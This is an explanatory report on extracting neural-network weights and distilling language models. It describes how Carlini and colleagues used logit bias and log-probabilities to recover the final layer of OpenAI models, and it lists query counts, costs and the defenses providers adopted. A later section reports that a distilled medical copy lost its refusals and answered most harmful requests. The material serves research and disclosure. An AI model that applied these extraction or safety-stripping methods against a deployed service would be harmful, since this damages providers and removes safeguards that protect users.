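*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) continue work on this restricted setting. Hiding scores clearly makes weight recovery harder, but it would be unwise to treat the exponential complexity of the first attack as a permanent barrier.

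The table compares the main results. The query counts for the 2025 attacks include both the queries used to find the weights' absolute values and those used to find their signs.

| Attack | Target network | Parameters | Queries | Error of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential attack, 2020 | 784 inputs, one layer of 128 units | 100,480 | 3.0 million | At most 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Differential attack, 2020 | 80 inputs, layers of 40 and 20 units | 4,020 | 370,000 | At most 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
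| Polynomial-time sign recovery, 2024 | 3,072 inputs, eight layers of 256 units | 1.2 million | Not comparable | Signs only, with absolute values supplied |
| Hard-label attack, 2024 | 25,120 inputs, one layer of 4 units | 100,489 | 107 million | At most 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, after rescaling |
| Hard-label attack, 2024 | 3,072 inputs, one layer of 2 units | 6,149 | About 5 million | At most 2 × 10⁻⁴, after rescaling |
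| Deeper extraction, 2025 | 784 inputs, eight layers of 8 units | About 6,800 | About 300 million | Relative error of 3 × 10⁻⁵ or less on 75% of inputs |
| Deeper extraction, 2025 | 3,072 inputs, eight layers of 8 units | About 25,000 | About 930 million | Relative error of 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ or less on 74% of inputs |

### What the attacks take for granted

Every attack in the table assumes a fully connected ReLU network, in which each unit receives the outputs of every unit in the previous layer. The attacker knows how many layers and units there are and can send any list of numbers as an input. The network computes with 64-bit precision and returns its raw output in all but the hard-label attacks.

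The attacks assume that the attacker can choose inputs freely, which is a strong assumption. They move an input a minute distance and observe what changes, and the more accurate hard-label experiments located the boundary to within 10⁻¹⁴ or closer. A standard image file records each colour at one of 256 levels, so a service that accepts only such files couldn't receive these queries. Slope measurements also need precise outputs, because rounding an answer to a few decimal places hides the small differences on which they depend.

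Researchers have begun to remove these assumptions. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) extends the approach to a variant of the ReLU that scales negative values instead of replacing them with zero. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) covers networks whose architecture the attacker doesn't know, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) does the same for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

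In 2020, the most fundamental limit of these attacks seemed to be their reliance on ReLUs. Carlini and colleagues wrote that any activation without straight segments would stop their attack, but they didn't consider this a serious restriction because the leading models of the time used ReLUs or close relatives. Large language models mostly use smooth activations, which have no kinks. At the CRYPTO conference in August 2026, Asselineau and colleagues presented an extraction method for deep networks with non-linear activations, so smooth activations may not protect a network for long.

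### First steps towards transformers

A transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward blocks, which process each token's vector separately. Several papers from 2026 describe attempts to recover these components. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* covers blocks with smooth activations. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* covers gated blocks, which multiply two functions of the input.

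The second of these papers states explicitly how its experiment falls short of an attack on a complete model. The attacker sends vectors directly into a single block, reads the vectors that come out, and knows the block's dimensions, activation function and output format. The experiment doesn't test whether an attacker could control the block's input through a model's earlier layers or infer its output through the later ones.

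Kim and Kim come closer to recovering a whole model with a theoretical method for a one-layer transformer whose attention heads feed into a ReLU network. The ReLUs normally obscure what the heads compute, but an attacker can cancel their effect with two queries, the second of which reverses the sign of every number in the input. The reversal leaves the attention weights the same but changes the value entering each ReLU from z to −z. Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, subtracting the second output from the first gives the output that the attention heads would have produced without the ReLUs.

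A chatbot customer couldn't use this trick, because there's no way to type the negative of a word. Bhattamishra and colleagues, who studied the simpler case of attention alone, say their analysis has no immediate implications for real systems.

### Recovering the last layer of a production model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) succeeded against commercial language models by starting at the output instead of the input. At the output, a transformer has a simple structure that doesn't depend on its other layers.

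A language model converts the prompt into a hidden vector of h numbers, where h is the model's width. The final layer then multiplies this vector by a matrix W to produce one logit for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. One version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its 32,000 logits depend on only 4,096 numbers and can't all vary independently.

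A toy model with six tokens and a width of 2 shows how this gives the width away. Suppose an attacker sends three prompts and sees these logits:

| Token | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

In every row, the value for C is twice the value for A plus the value for B. The third prompt adds no new direction, and no further prompt would, because every column is a combination of the same two. The table's rank, which is its number of independent columns, is 2, the same as the model's width.

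The attacker can also recover most of the final layer from the same table. In this example, the true matrix W has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1), (−1, 1) and (0, 2), and the hidden vectors for A and B are (1, 1) and (1, 2). Columns A and B together form the matrix W·G, where G is the two-by-two matrix whose columns are those hidden vectors. The attacker sees W·G but doesn't know G, so the first row of the attacker's copy is (1, 1) instead of (1, 0).

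More queries of the same kind can't resolve this, because W·G produces the same logits as W if the hidden vectors are multiplied by the inverse of G. The attacker has therefore recovered the layer only up to a linear transformation, which leaves h² of its l × h numbers undetermined, or 4 of 12 in the toy model. The paper proves that exact recovery of W is impossible for a transformer with the usual shortcut connections between layers. In theory an attacker could reduce the undetermined part to about half of h², but the paper gives no efficient way to do so.

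Real logits contain rounding errors, which make every column look slightly independent of the others. The authors therefore calculated how much each independent direction contributed to the table and looked for a sudden drop. With Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model of width 2,048, the drop appeared once they had collected slightly more than 2,048 sets of logits. They tested six open-weight models, including one with 65 billion parameters, and for five of them the estimate was within one dimension of the true width. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of 768, and they concluded that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

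### From an API to the logits

The authors knew of no production API that returned the full set of logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also had a setting called logit bias, which let customers raise or lower the scores of up to 300 chosen tokens to steer a model towards or away from particular words.

The attacker raised the scores of four unlikely tokens by a known amount so that they joined the model's most likely token in the top five. Subtracting that amount from the reported values gave the original difference between each of the four and the most likely token. Repeating this for other groups of four gave the relative logits of as many tokens as the attacker wanted, using one query for every four tokens.

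Removing the log-probabilities meant the attack needed more queries, but it still worked. As long as customers could adjust logit bias, an attacker could find how far to raise each token's bias before the model chose it, which reveals the same difference. The best version of this attack took 3.7 queries per logit and was accurate to about 18 bits, compared with 23 bits when log-probabilities were available.

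The team, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, ran the attack on five OpenAI models, the only production models for which they had permission in advance.

| OpenAI model | Width found | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
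| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the team not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. For ada and babbage, the researchers also compared the recovered layers with the real ones and found a typical error below 7 × 10⁻⁴ after adjusting for the unknown linear transformation. They chose not to extract the final layers of the other three models because they wanted to keep those weights secure, so the costs shown for them are estimates. They deleted the data from the attack afterwards.

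This evidence is unusually strong because OpenAI confirmed the results by comparing them with the actual weights. Outsiders normally have no way to check what they infer about a closed model. The low prices are also informative, though mainly about this layer. The attack on ada used up to 20 million queries but was cheap because each query was only a few tokens long.

Finlayson and colleagues (2024) independently found the same weakness at about the same time. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues cite this as a reason to publish such findings, since malicious attackers could have found the weakness too.

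### How the providers responded

Before publishing, the researchers notified every provider they knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper suggests several such defenses. For example, refusing requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities makes the attack about ten times as expensive. A provider could also replace logit bias with a list of forbidden words, which would stop the attack while preserving one of the main uses of logit bias.

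Another option is to mislead the attacker about the model's width. In one experiment, adding artificial dimensions to the final layer of GPT-2 Small and feeding them random noise made the model's width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768. The noise was too weak to affect the model's predictions noticeably.

These fixes addressed one combination of features that providers had added for customers' convenience, but the mathematical weakness remains in any model whose vocabulary is larger than its width. The paper warned that other settings, such as unrestricted control over the sampling temperature, might also reveal logits, and that hiding logits completely could be difficult while customers want access to them.

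### How much of the model this recovers

The final layer is a small part of a large model. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 4,096, so its final layer has about 131 million weights, or 1.9% of the total. The 65-billion-parameter version has a width of 8,192, so its final layer has about 262 million weights, or 0.4%. About a quarter of those 262 million weights remain undetermined because of the unknown transformation. The final layer's share of the total tends to fall as models grow, since developers add and widen layers while the model still has only one final layer.

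Most of the model's computation happens before the final layer, in the layers that produce the hidden vector. The final layer only converts that vector into scores for words, so someone who holds only the last matrix can't generate an answer to a prompt. They can do some analysis, such as using a full set of logits to calculate the hidden vector in the copy's own coordinates. The vector's width also gives a rough indication of the model's total size, which companies often keep secret. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues nevertheless saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer, and presented the attack as proof that outsiders could extract precise weights from a deployed transformer.

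"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports no obvious way to extend its attack beyond the final layer, because the attack relies on that layer being linear and the steps before it aren't. Differential attacks can't recover the earlier layers either, and model size is only one of the obstacles. These attacks measure how the output's slope responds to tiny changes in the input, but API customers can only send whole tokens. APIs also return answers with limited precision, and the methods available in 2024 couldn't handle attention, normalisation or the shortcut connections between layers.

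The paper identifies one way an attacker might improve the copy of the layer already recovered. Providers often store weights in only 4 or 8 bits, so each weight can take only a small set of values. Infinitely many matrices fit the logits, but only one should consist entirely of permitted values, and an attacker who found it would have an almost exact copy of the layer. Finding it is computationally hard in general, though it might not be in particular cases.

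As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a fuller recovery of a production language model's weights. The transformer attacks from August 2026 still assume direct access to a single block or a one-layer model, which suggests that the obstacles listed in 2024 remain. A secret attack is possible, but the attacker would have to solve several problems that are unsolved in published research. A thief who wants a working language model can't yet realistically compute its weights from its answers instead of stealing the file. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues left open whether their kind of attack adds much to the risk from distillation.

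## Experiments that train a copy on a model's outputs

Someone who can't compute a language model's weights from its answers can still distil the model by training another one, the student, on those answers. In practice, the student may achieve high fidelity or similar accuracy, but not functional equivalence. Experiments since 2019 have measured how closely students match the original model, and the results depend heavily on what the student could already do before this training.

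### From prompts to a trained student

A copyist first collects prompts from public data sets and from conversations that users have posted online, and can use a language model to write more in the same style. The copyist then sends the prompts to the teacher, stores the answers, and trains the student to predict each answer from its prompt, one token at a time. The student is usually an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Developers call further training of an existing model fine-tuning, or supervised fine-tuning when the model learns from examples of good answers.

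Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the teacher's. Suppose the teacher returns a probability p(v) for every token v in the vocabulary, and the student's own probabilities are q(v). The usual loss at each position is then the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) · ln(p(v)/q(v))

The loss is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the teacher returns only text, the copyist sees each token y that the teacher wrote but not the teacher's probabilities. The loss is then the next-token cross-entropy, −ln q(y), which falls as the student gives y a higher probability.

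For example, suppose the teacher gives the next word a probability of 0.6 of being "doctor", 0.3 of being "nurse" and 0.1 of being "surgeon", while the student's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The KL divergence is 0.04, and reducing it to zero would raise the student's probability for "doctor" to 0.6, lower "surgeon" to 0.1 and leave "nurse" at 0.3. If the copyist sees only that the teacher wrote "doctor", the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Reducing this loss also raises the student's probability for "doctor", but the word alone doesn't show how the teacher divides the rest between "nurse" and "surgeon".

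With enough randomly sampled answers, the two losses are lowest for the same student, because the average cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus a constant, here 0.90, that doesn't depend on the student. But estimating the 0.1 for "surgeon" to within about 0.01 takes roughly 900 samples of the same position, whereas an interface that returns probabilities gives the figure in one query. Prompts rarely repeat in practice, so the student has to learn from samples of similar passages. A service that always returns its most probable token reveals even less, because repeating the query never shows the alternatives.

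### Four uses of a teacher

Fine-tuning on answers is one of four ways CNAS describes to use a stronger model, which apply at different stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the internet. Supervised fine-tuning follows, and then often reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the developer rewards successful attempts.

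A teacher can generate synthetic data (invented tasks, scenarios and answers), which the student's developer can use at any of these stages. It can also supply chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Training on them gives the student the steps to a result as well as the result. Many US developers hide their models' chains of thought for this reason, though CNAS says some prompts can still get models to reveal them.

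In data cleaning, the teacher removes duplicates, junk and subtle reasoning errors from text the developer already has, so the student may never train on a sentence the teacher wrote. In reinforcement learning, the teacher can grade the student's attempts. Some tasks need a very capable grader. CNAS gives the example of converting an entire codebase to another programming language, which is much harder to judge than a simple sum that almost any model can check.

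Sources disagree about how much grading contributes. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that the strongest models add little as graders, because grading in reinforcement learning is messy and using such models at the scale it requires costs too much. In his view, distillation matters mainly in supervised fine-tuning, where around a million prompts with good answers can get a student model started in a new field. Developers then do a lot of filtering, further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Lambert works at the Allen Institute for AI, which develops open models, and CNAS is arguing for restrictions, so neither is neutral. Neither offers an experiment that isolates the effect of grading.

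On-policy distillation is a more powerful form of grading, but it requires more than text. The student writes an answer, and the teacher scores every token of it. Training then reduces the reverse KL divergence, Σᵥ q(v) · ln(q(v)/p(v)), where q is the student's probability for each token and p is the teacher's. This penalises the student for choosing tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole attempt, which provides much less information about where the attempt went wrong. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an article from the model-hosting site Hugging Face, describes how several developers now use on-policy distillation. The developers of Qwen3, a family of Chinese open-weight models, reported that it gave better results than reinforcement learning in about a tenth of the computing time.

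To compute that loss, a developer needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote. Someone who holds the teacher's weights can always calculate them, but an interface that returns only text doesn't provide them. Restricting access to the weights therefore still prevents outsiders from using one of the most efficient ways to distil a model, but they can collect the model's answers, which were all the earliest experiments relied on.

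### Copying classifiers

Jagielski and colleagues, whose grades of copy this report uses, tested this method on an image classifier with 193 million parameters. Its developers had trained it on a billion Instagram images that the attackers couldn't see. The attackers used the classifier to label pictures from ImageNet, a public collection, ignoring the labels that came with them. They compared students trained on the classifier's labels with otherwise identical students trained on ImageNet's own labels.

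Training on the classifier's answers instead of ImageNet's labels improved accuracy only modestly. With a tenth of the images, about 130,000, the larger of two student networks had the right category among its top five guesses 84.8% of the time when trained on the answers and 83.5% when trained on the labels. With all 1.3 million images, the figures were 94.3% and 93.7%. The classifier itself scored 97.2%, so its answers about public images transferred only part of what it had learned from the billion private ones. Training on probabilities for just the top five categories, instead of all 1,000, made almost no difference.

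Agreement can be a poor sign of copying because two competent models are both usually right, and so agree most of the time. In the same experiment, the student trained only on ImageNet's labels scored 95.1% on the paper's measure of agreement with the classifier, compared with 96.2% for the student trained on the classifier's outputs.

Attackers can also train an accurate copy from only a few of the target's answers. In a test on small colour photographs in ten categories, a student trained on 250 of the target's answers alone was right 53% of the time. The researchers raised this to 88% with a method that also learned from unlabelled photographs, while the target scored about 96%. A provider that counts queries may therefore underestimate what a customer can do with them, at least in fields where unlabelled data is plentiful.

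However, the fidelity that training can achieve is limited. In the experiment with clothing pictures described earlier, fidelity rose only to 93.7% when the student was also given the target's starting weights and the order of its training data, because small variations in how graphics chips do arithmetic made the two networks diverge.

Language services proved easier to copy because an attacker could start from the same public model as the service, an advantage that also matters for later models. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) studied services built on BERT, a language model whose weights Google had released. A company would fine-tune BERT for one task and sell access to the result. The researchers fine-tuned their own copy of BERT on the service's answers, without any of the company's training data.

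Training the copy did not require sensible questions. Some queries were random strings of words, and others were passages from Wikipedia, with meaningless questions attached where the task required a question. In the table, the score for finding an answer in a passage is F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Target's score | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
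|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is positive or negative | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Answering yes-or-no questions about a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% |

The copy did worst on yes-or-no questions, where it barely beat the 62.1% it would have scored by always giving the more common answer. With 50 times as many queries, at an estimated cost of $516, it reached 72.7%. When the original model returned only the winning label, without probabilities, the copies' accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on each of the three tasks where the researchers tried this.

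The copies were less faithful than their scores suggest. The Wikipedia-trained copy agreed with the target at 86.6 F1 on real questions about passages, but at only 59.2 F1 on new nonsense questions like those used to train it. Krishna and colleagues concluded that the copy and target were far from functionally equivalent.

Much of the attackers' success came from starting with a pre-trained model that anyone could download. Its weights supplied most of the copy's knowledge of language, and the target's answers taught it the task. When the attackers replaced BERT with a network that had no such pre-training and used the same Wikipedia queries, the copy's score for finding answers fell from 86.1 to 58.9. The same network reached 79.5 when trained on real questions with BERT's answers, so it was capable of learning the task. Starting from XLNet, a stronger public model than BERT, raised the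 score to 89.2, even though the target was still a BERT model.

### Style and ability in copies of ChatGPT

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, handled a much wider range of tasks than the BERT services, and OpenAI had not built it from public weights that attackers could also start from. Developers soon fine-tuned open models on its answers, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested those claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by building their own copies.

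The researchers used three base models: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. Their main training set contained conversations that users had already posted online, including about 50,000 dialogues from a sharing site, so they didn't have to query ChatGPT for it. They varied the amount of training text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which.

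The workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But training on the conversations didn't improve the copies' scores on any of the standard tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, and sometimes lowered them. Adding more conversations didn't help, but using a larger base model did.

The crowd workers had been responding to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model did so 13% of the time and the copy trained on the most data did so 81% of the time, close to ChatGPT's 83% consistency with itself. The copies had also picked up ChatGPT's confident tone. In one example, a copy gave an explanation of a technical method that was as well organised as ChatGPT's but completely wrong. The researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge, and it favoured the copies much as the workers did.

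Copying a single skill worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge, and trained the copies on those alone. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 on the test before any copying, 15 after training on the broad conversations, and 27 after training on the targeted questions. ChatGPT scored 31. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 17, 10 and 22.

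Gudibande and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that pre-training supplies most of a model's ability, while light fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use what it has already learned. They thought that matching ChatGPT broadly from a weaker base model would take a set of answers far closer in size to a pre-training set. The paper is now mainly of historical interest because it tested a limited version of distillation, in which the copies were trained on ordinary answers, most of which showed little reasoning. Gudibande and colleagues noted that they hadn't tried using the teacher for reinforcement learning or choosing prompts more cleverly, and said that either might change the result.

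### What reasoning traces changed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before answering. An earlier version, R1-Zero, learned to do this through reinforcement learning without worked examples. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that this training raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition mathematics problems, from 15.6% to 71.0%.

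DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 of R1's outputs, of which roughly 600,000 were reasoning traces. This was authorised distillation, since DeepSeek owned R1. But the training used only R1's text, not its output probabilities, so an outsider who could read the same reasoning could have used the same method.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, compares the teacher with four of its students. MATH is another set of competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

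| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

These scores don't show what the students could do before distillation. In *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, Wani, Page and colleagues (2026) measured 10% on AIME and 30.4% on GPQA for an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and 50.4% and 49% for the version distilled from R1. The distilled model also outscored an ordinary Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which scored 22.5% and 46.7%. The copies of ChatGPT had shown no comparable improvement on tests of ability.

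DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning on a small model, a Qwen base with 32 billion parameters. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* reports that the distilled versions did better than models trained directly with reinforcement learning. A plausible reason is that a weaker model rarely solves hard problems by trial and error, so it has few successes to learn from, whereas distillation trains it on successful attempts from the start. The comparison covers DeepSeek's own training recipe, and a longer or better-tuned run of reinforcement learning might have done better.

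The result also depends on someone having already done the reinforcement learning. R1's students learned strategies that DeepSeek had paid to discover in a larger model. This fits the economic argument about extraction well, since discovering the strategies cost much more than transferring them by training on the traces.

### How much the base model already knew

The students may have learned new abilities from R1's traces, or they may have learned to use abilities they already had. If they mostly learned to use existing abilities, a weak base model would limit the copy, however good the teacher was.

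The clearest evidence that a copy draws on knowledge it already has is how little training data it can need. In s1, another project from early 2025, researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on reasoning traces for 1,000 questions, and it improved greatly on competition mathematics. A thousand worked solutions can't contain much of mathematics, so the model must have learned most of what it needed in pre-training. The examples seem to have taught it to work at length and check its work.

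Epoch AI's table also suggests that a student's prior knowledge matters, since the smallest student did far worse on AIME than the largest. But smaller models can also store less of what they learn, both in pretraining and from the teacher, so the scores can't separate weak prior knowledge from a limited ability to learn from the teacher. On GPQA, which offers four answers to each question, the smallest student scored 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Its MATH score of 83.9% is much closer to the teacher's, perhaps because many MATH problems depend more on method than on specialised facts.

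Estimates of the computation distillation requires often leave out the training of the base model. Wani and colleagues calculated that producing one distilled 8-billion-parameter Qwen model took over 2,000 times less computation than training its ordinary counterpart. They used the standard approximations that training a model takes about 6 × N × D operations and generating text takes about 2 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed.

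Training the ordinary model, which has 8 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens takes 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. For distillation, the estimate assumes 600 million tokens. Generating them with a teacher of 685 billion parameters and training the student on them takes 8.5 × 10²⁰ operations.

The ratio is correct, but distillation did not replace pre-training. The distilled model started from the pre-trained Qwen model, so it needed those 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations as well. Distillation added about 0.05% to the total.

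The assumed number of tokens also looks low. The estimate uses 750 tokens for each of the 800,000 samples, while Epoch AI puts the total at around 4 billion tokens, or 5,000 per sample. With Epoch AI's figure, the same formula gives nearly seven times as much compute for distillation, though still only about 0.3% of the compute for pre-training. However, the formula also overestimates compute by including all of the teacher's parameters, when R1 uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

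A copyist who can download a good base model spends very little, because someone else has paid for the pre-training and the teacher's provider runs the computers that generate the answers. The teacher's answers save much less for someone who has to build the base model first. The cost premise behind weight controls therefore fails most completely where strong open-weight models are available, since they supply a large part of the copy.

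### When distillation beats ordinary training

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge and colleagues, 2025) uses controlled training runs to study how much of a student's quality comes from its teacher. Comparing finished models can't show this, because models from different developers differ in many ways at once. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many controlled runs, that predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it.

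The law predicts a distilled student's loss from the student's size, its number of training tokens and the teacher's own loss. More parameters and more tokens both lower the student's loss, with diminishing returns. A better teacher helps up to a point, but if the teacher is much more capable than the student, the student can do worse than it would have with a weaker teacher. Under some conditions, a student outperforms its teacher.

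If a suitable teacher already exists, or if it will serve many students, distillation gives a better student than ordinary training for the same computation, up to a threshold that rises with the student's size. Beyond that threshold, ordinary training catches up. A developer who needs only one student and would also have to train the teacher usually does better to train the student directly.

Someone copying a commercial model is in a favourable position because another company has already trained the teacher. Even so, the scaling law can't be used to estimate the cost of extraction. In the experiments behind it, the students learned to match the teacher's full probabilities during pre-training, while an API customer typically fine-tunes a pre-trained model on text from the teacher. The law also predicts average loss on text, which can improve without a matching gain in a particular skill.

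In line with the warning about overly strong teachers, Lambert reports that developers of open reasoning models have struggled to switch to the strongest available teachers, and that a smaller, less obvious model often works better. If he is right, restricting access to the newest models would reduce the benefit of distillation less than one would expect from their benchmark rankings.

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much distillation reduces the pre-training computation needed to reach a given score, by comparing public results for the distilled Qwen models with those for other models. The reduction appeared to be several-fold for GPQA and a factor of hundreds or more for MATH. This large difference suggests that distillation transfers some skills far better than others, or that the training data happened to suit one of the tests.

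Savings are smaller on broader sets of tests. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size while using a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper bound on distillation's savings. Epoch AI also takes OpenAI's "mini" models to be distilled from larger ones. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although GPT-5-mini did markedly worse on some benchmarks.

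Epoch AI concludes that distillation may give a several-fold saving in computation across a broad range of abilities, and calls the evidence patchy. That level of confidence seems right, because Epoch AI compared published scores rather than training the same model with and without a teacher's answers, and some of its comparisons measured tokens while others measured parameters. A several-fold saving would still seriously weaken the cost premise. A copyist would pay a substantial share of the cost of a broadly capable model, and much less for a model that only has to do well at one thing.

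### Tasks unlike the training prompts

Most of these measurements test copies on tasks close to the ones they trained on. Copies do worse on tasks that differ from their training. Training on broad conversations didn't help the ChatGPT copies answer factual questions, and the BERT copies often gave different answers from their target on unusual inputs. Epoch AI suspects that distilled models are more likely to do well on a chosen set of benchmarks than in general use, and notes that OpenAI's smaller models often fall behind when a task requires recalling facts.

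Imitating reasoning seems to generalise more than imitating style did, since models trained on R1's outputs also improved on the science questions in GPQA. This is still a modest test of generalisation, because GPQA, like AIME, consists of self-contained questions with definite answers, which are well suited to a chain of thought.

The published scores for R1's students come from single questions, so they give little indication of how well agentic ability transfers. In an agentic task, a model works through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, and each action changes what it faces next. A student trained only on successful attempts may not know how to recover from a mistake its teacher never made. Governments concerned about cyberattacks care most about agentic tasks.

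Developers' known practices suggest that agentic skill can pass from one model to another under good conditions. Hugging Face describes developers who train separate expert models in mathematics, coding and agentic tasks, then distil them into one student model by having the experts score every token the student writes. The experts are usually the same size as the student and built from the same base model. These developers hold the weights of every model involved, so their results can't show how well an outsider would do with only recorded answers.

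Epoch AI doubts that training on a teacher's answers alone would be enough. It expects that a developer who wants reasoning across many environments would need large-scale reinforcement learning and the infrastructure to run it, even after a good start from a teacher. Lambert likewise describes fine-tuning on a teacher's answers as the beginning of a long process, and thinks distillation has contributed less to final performance as developers have spent more on reinforcement learning. Both are informed opinions, not measurements. CNAS adds that a teacher's value as a grader probably differs greatly between problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve and those that take 10 million, so results from short problems may not apply to long ones.

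### Whether safeguards transfer

A commercial model usually refuses some requests, such as requests for help with weapons. If a copy learned to refuse the same requests, extraction would spread the model's restrictions along with its abilities. Two experiments reached opposite results on whether a copy learns these refusals.

Gudibande and colleagues gave the ChatGPT copies prompts designed to provoke offensive text. Copies trained on more of ChatGPT's answers produced less of it. The copies had learned to decline in a similar way to ChatGPT.

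Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, found that a copy can also be less safe than either its teacher or the model it started from. They queried the teacher, a medical language model called Meditron-7B, as though it were a closed service. They sent it 48,000 ordinary medical questions from public data sets and used 25,000 of the answers to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model. They trained only a small set of added weights, which took 16 hours on one GPU, and put the cost at about $12.

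They then tested the teacher, the original LLaMA-3 model and the copy on 50 harmful medical requests they had written. Another model, LLaMA Guard, classified each reply as safe or unsafe.

| Model | Answered instead of refusing | Replies classified as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (teacher) | 14% | 66% |
| LLaMA-3 8B before copying | 78% | 46% |
| Copy | 94% | 86% |

The first test used only fifty prompts, but the copy also ranked as the least safe model in a second test with 5,000 machine-written prompts. LLaMA Guard classified 65% of the copy's replies as unsafe, compared with 49% for the teacher and 48% for the original LLaMA-3 model.

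The two columns for the teacher are hard to reconcile. Meditron gave a real answer to only seven of the 50 requests (14%), yet LLaMA Guard classified 33 of its replies as unsafe. Jahan and Sun must have counted at least 26 of those 33 as refusals. Either the classifier was too strict or their definition of refusal was too broad, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than the percentages.

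The paper's claim that the copy closely reproduced the teacher's medical ability has weaker support. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning to the teacher's answers, the copy's answers to ordinary questions scored 0.42, while the original LLaMA-3 model's scored 0.50. On another measure, the copy scored slightly higher than the original, 0.35 to 0.32. By both measures, the copy was closer to the model it started from than to Meditron. The study also didn't check whether the unsafe replies were accurate enough to help anyone cause harm.

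Jahan and Sun attribute the loss of safety to distillation, but they didn't train a comparison model on medical answers from another source. Any fine-tuning on material without refusals might have had a similar effect. The original LLaMA-3 model already answered 78% of the harmful requests, so the copy had few safeguards to lose.

The two studies probably got different results because they used different training data. Conversations between the public and ChatGPT include requests that it declined, so the students learned from examples of refusal. Medical exam questions give a model little reason to refuse, so the student trained on them learned only to answer. If this explanation is right, a copy inherits refusals when its training data includes them, and whoever trains the copy decides whether to include them.

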